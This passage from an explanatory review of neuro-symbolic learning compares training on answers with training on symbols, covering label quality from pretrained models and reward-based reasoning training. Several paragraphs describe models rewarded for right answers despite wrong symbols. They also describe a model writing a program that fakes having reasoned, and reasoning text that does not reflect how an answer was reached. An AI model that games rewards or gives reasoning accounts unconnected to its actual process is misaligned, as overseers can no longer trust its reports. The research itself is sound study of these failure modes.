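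Starting from a pretrained model can help when the program is correct but ambiguous, because training strengthens whichever consistent interpretation is already most probable under the network. A model that already tends to label pedestrians correctly should therefore continue to do so. A pretrained start doesn't protect against a faulty program. With the faulty botanical key, for example, training pushes hardest against a model that accurately classifies the smooth-looking leaves of species A.

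Fine-tuning a model on symbols avoids rewarding it for misreporting them. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* compares this with fine-tuning on answers. In both cases, the model was trained on images with three objects and tested on images with more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Exclusive-or: 3 bits | Exclusive-or: 7 bits | Shapes and colors: 3 objects | Shapes and colors: 7 objects |
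|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers, no program | 99.8 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| Prompted, exact program | 97.4 | 60.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned on symbols, exact program | 99.8 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 97.4 |

With five bits, the model fine-tuned on answers had already fallen to 46.6%, slightly below guessing. It had no program and had to learn the rule as well as the symbols, so it may have failed to learn the rule rather than the symbols. The results therefore don't directly test fine-tuning through a program, but they show that a model can answer the training task almost perfectly using a method that works only for three objects, and that training on symbols carried over much better.

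### Symbol labels from pretrained models

Stein and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of prompting. For specialised fields with little pretraining data, they suggest fine-tuning, which needs less data than training from scratch. For users who cannot afford a large model, they suggest using the large model to train a small one.

The digit reader in DeepProbLog has about 44,000 parameters, and the largest Qwen model in the comparison has over 1.6 million times as many. Marra and colleagues argue that researchers should weigh money, energy and hardware alongside accuracy, and that explicit rules might make smaller models sufficient. They also warn that a small model trained on a pretrained model's labels can inherit its errors. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the idea that scaling up models is enough. Their objection favours keeping an explicit program,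 as neuro-symbolic prompting does.

Researchers have measured the quality of such labels mainly for concept bottleneck models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared labels from three older pretrained models with expert labels. On photographs of birds, the best labeler found 90% of the features present, and 97% of the features it reported were correct. On simple rendered objects, the best labeler found 30% of the features present, and 32% of those it reported were correct. The researchers suspect the scores were lower because the rendered images looked unlike anything in the pretraining data.

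Models trained on poor labels can still give accurate answers. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports one that scored 99 out of 100 when predicting the gender of celebrities, but only 58 on its symbols. A model trained on expert labels scored 96 and 77. These models learn their final layer, so no fixed program caused the gap between answers and symbols.

Debole and colleagues then added a small number of expert labels. Their method represents each image by a pretrained model's features and estimates its symbols from labeled images with similar features. It uses the uncertainty of these estimates to choose what experts should label next. The table shows F1 scores for the symbols.

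| Images | Labels from pretrained models only (best of three methods) | With expert labels for 340 images | All training images labeled by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects | 57 | 91 | 99 |
| Celebrity faces | 58 | 69 | 77 |
| Birds | 79 | 89 | 86 |
| Skin lesions | 42 | 67 | 65 |

The middle column shows the better of two versions that use different pretrained models. The 340 images make up 0.7% to 7% of each training set. For skin lesions, the three methods without expert labels ranked the symbols little better than chance, as expected in a specialised field. A few hundred expert labels were enough to match a conventional model trained on 7,000 labelled images.

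So the pretrained features were useful even where the model's own labels were poor. This matters when choosing between training and prompting, because developers can use a pretrained model for its features and still tell it what the symbols mean. The experiments used small, older models, and current ones would probably label rendered objects better. For microscope images, results from Rasheed and colleagues suggest that labels are still poor. GPT-6 Astra could often locate a cell nucleus but had trouble naming its type, and it scored 23.8, far below a specialist model's 57.1.

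### When a model also writes the program

Stein and colleagues regard the choice of symbols and program as the main remaining problem. Their examples include ChatGPT writing correct code for a simple statistic but wrong code for a CLEVR question.

When a model writes the program, a correct answer can come from wrong symbols, a wrong program, or two mistakes that cancel out, as in the joint shortcuts of systems that learn their rules. A model that is given the picture while it writes the program could even predict "sphere" from the picture and write a program that always returns that answer. The system would then appear to have reasoned from symbols when it had not.

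*VIRO* (2026) finds the object in an image that a phrase describes. A language model writes the program from the phrase alone, so it cannot tailor the program to an answer it has already guessed from the image. A validator then checks that the program uses only permitted operations in the correct form, which catches misspelled commands and missing arguments. It would not catch a well-formed program that searches to the left when the phrase contains "right".

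Running the program on other scenes with known symbols can catch such errors, much as additional inputs expose spurious programs in semantic parsing. CLEVR objects have three shapes. If these are equally common, a program that always returns "sphere" would be right about a third of the time and would have a 1 in 243 chance of passing five independent scenes.

Even a correct program can give wrong answers if the models it calls misread the image. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* also tested ViperGPT, in which GPT-4o writes a program that calls other pretrained models. The programs were correct, but accuracy ranged from 84.7% on seven colored shapes to 0.04% on sums with seven digits. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the object detection model, which worked on shapes but failed on digits.

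To locate such failures, *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a model on the same question in three ways: extracting the relevant facts from the image, solving the problem from the correct facts without the image, and answering directly from the image. The paper calls it a composition failure when the model passes the first two tests but fails the third. It uses the scores to classify wrong answers, but they could also flag right answers as suspicious when the extracted facts are incorrect. Such a mismatch would not prove that the model used the incorrect facts to reach its answer, because the extraction and the answer come from separate calls.

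### Models rewarded for their answers

Developers also train language models to reason in text by rewarding correct final answers. This resembles program supervision, and in a simple case the two give nearly the same gradient. Suppose the model writes a chain of reasoning $r$ and then an answer, and receives a reward $R(r)$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Treat each possible chain as a single option with probability $p(r)$ and its own logit $z_r$. The expected reward is $J = \sum_r p(r)R(r)$, and the softmax derivative gives

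$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_r} = p(r)\,\bigl(R(r) - J\bigr).$$

For program supervision with one logit per combination of symbols $c$, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial z_c} = \frac{p(c)\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[\text{program}(c)=y] - P\bigr)}{P},$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. $J$ is also the probability of a correct answer, so the two formulas differ only in the division by $P$. Both strengthen whatever leads to the right answer, in proportion to how probable it already is. In the example with images of a 3 and a 2, the reward would push the wrong reading (1, 4) up by 0.25 × 0.69 ≈ 0.17 and the correct reading by only 0.06 × 0.69 ≈ 0.04.

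Real training samples a limited number of chains and updates weights that all the chains share. The larger difference is that no fixed program connects the reasoning to the answer. A driving program that receives "pedestrian" must output "stop", but a language model can describe a leaf's edge wrongly and still name the right species from its color. The written steps may have had no effect on the answer, and Stein and colleagues likewise note that nothing guarantees such reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. One also cannot count the shortcuts in advance, because the rules can vary as freely as the symbols.

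Other differences help a pretrained model use symbols correctly. Words such as "pedestrian" already have a meaning from pretraining, so the model probably starts out favouring the correct one. Developers also reward the same model on many different tasks, which penalises a meaning that works for only one of them, much as a second question about the same digits can expose a misreading that gave the right answer to the first.

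Wüst and colleagues tested o1, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, on 100 puzzles. It stated the correct rules for 44 of them, but in only 14 of those cases it also classified all twelve pictures correctly and included the right rules when asked for several hypotheses. In many of the other 30, it misapplied the rule to individual pictures. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models infer a likely rule from the whole set without checking it against each picture. Some puzzles and their solutions may have been in the training data.

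The experiment does not show that rewards caused the mismatch. Models without o1's training had it too, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the reward depended on final answers. A controlled test would start with two copies of one model, reward one only for correct answers and the other for both correct answers and correct symbols, and compare their descriptions of new pictures.

Training on answers can reward a model for skipping reasoning steps, as an older case from question answering shows. According to Marconato and colleagues, Jiang and Bansal found in 2019 that models trained on questions with several steps often skipped some of them. When asked in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born, a model can pick Bloemfontein because the text mentions it near "Orange Free State", without working out that the author is Tolkien. The answer matches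 the training label whether or not the model takes that step.
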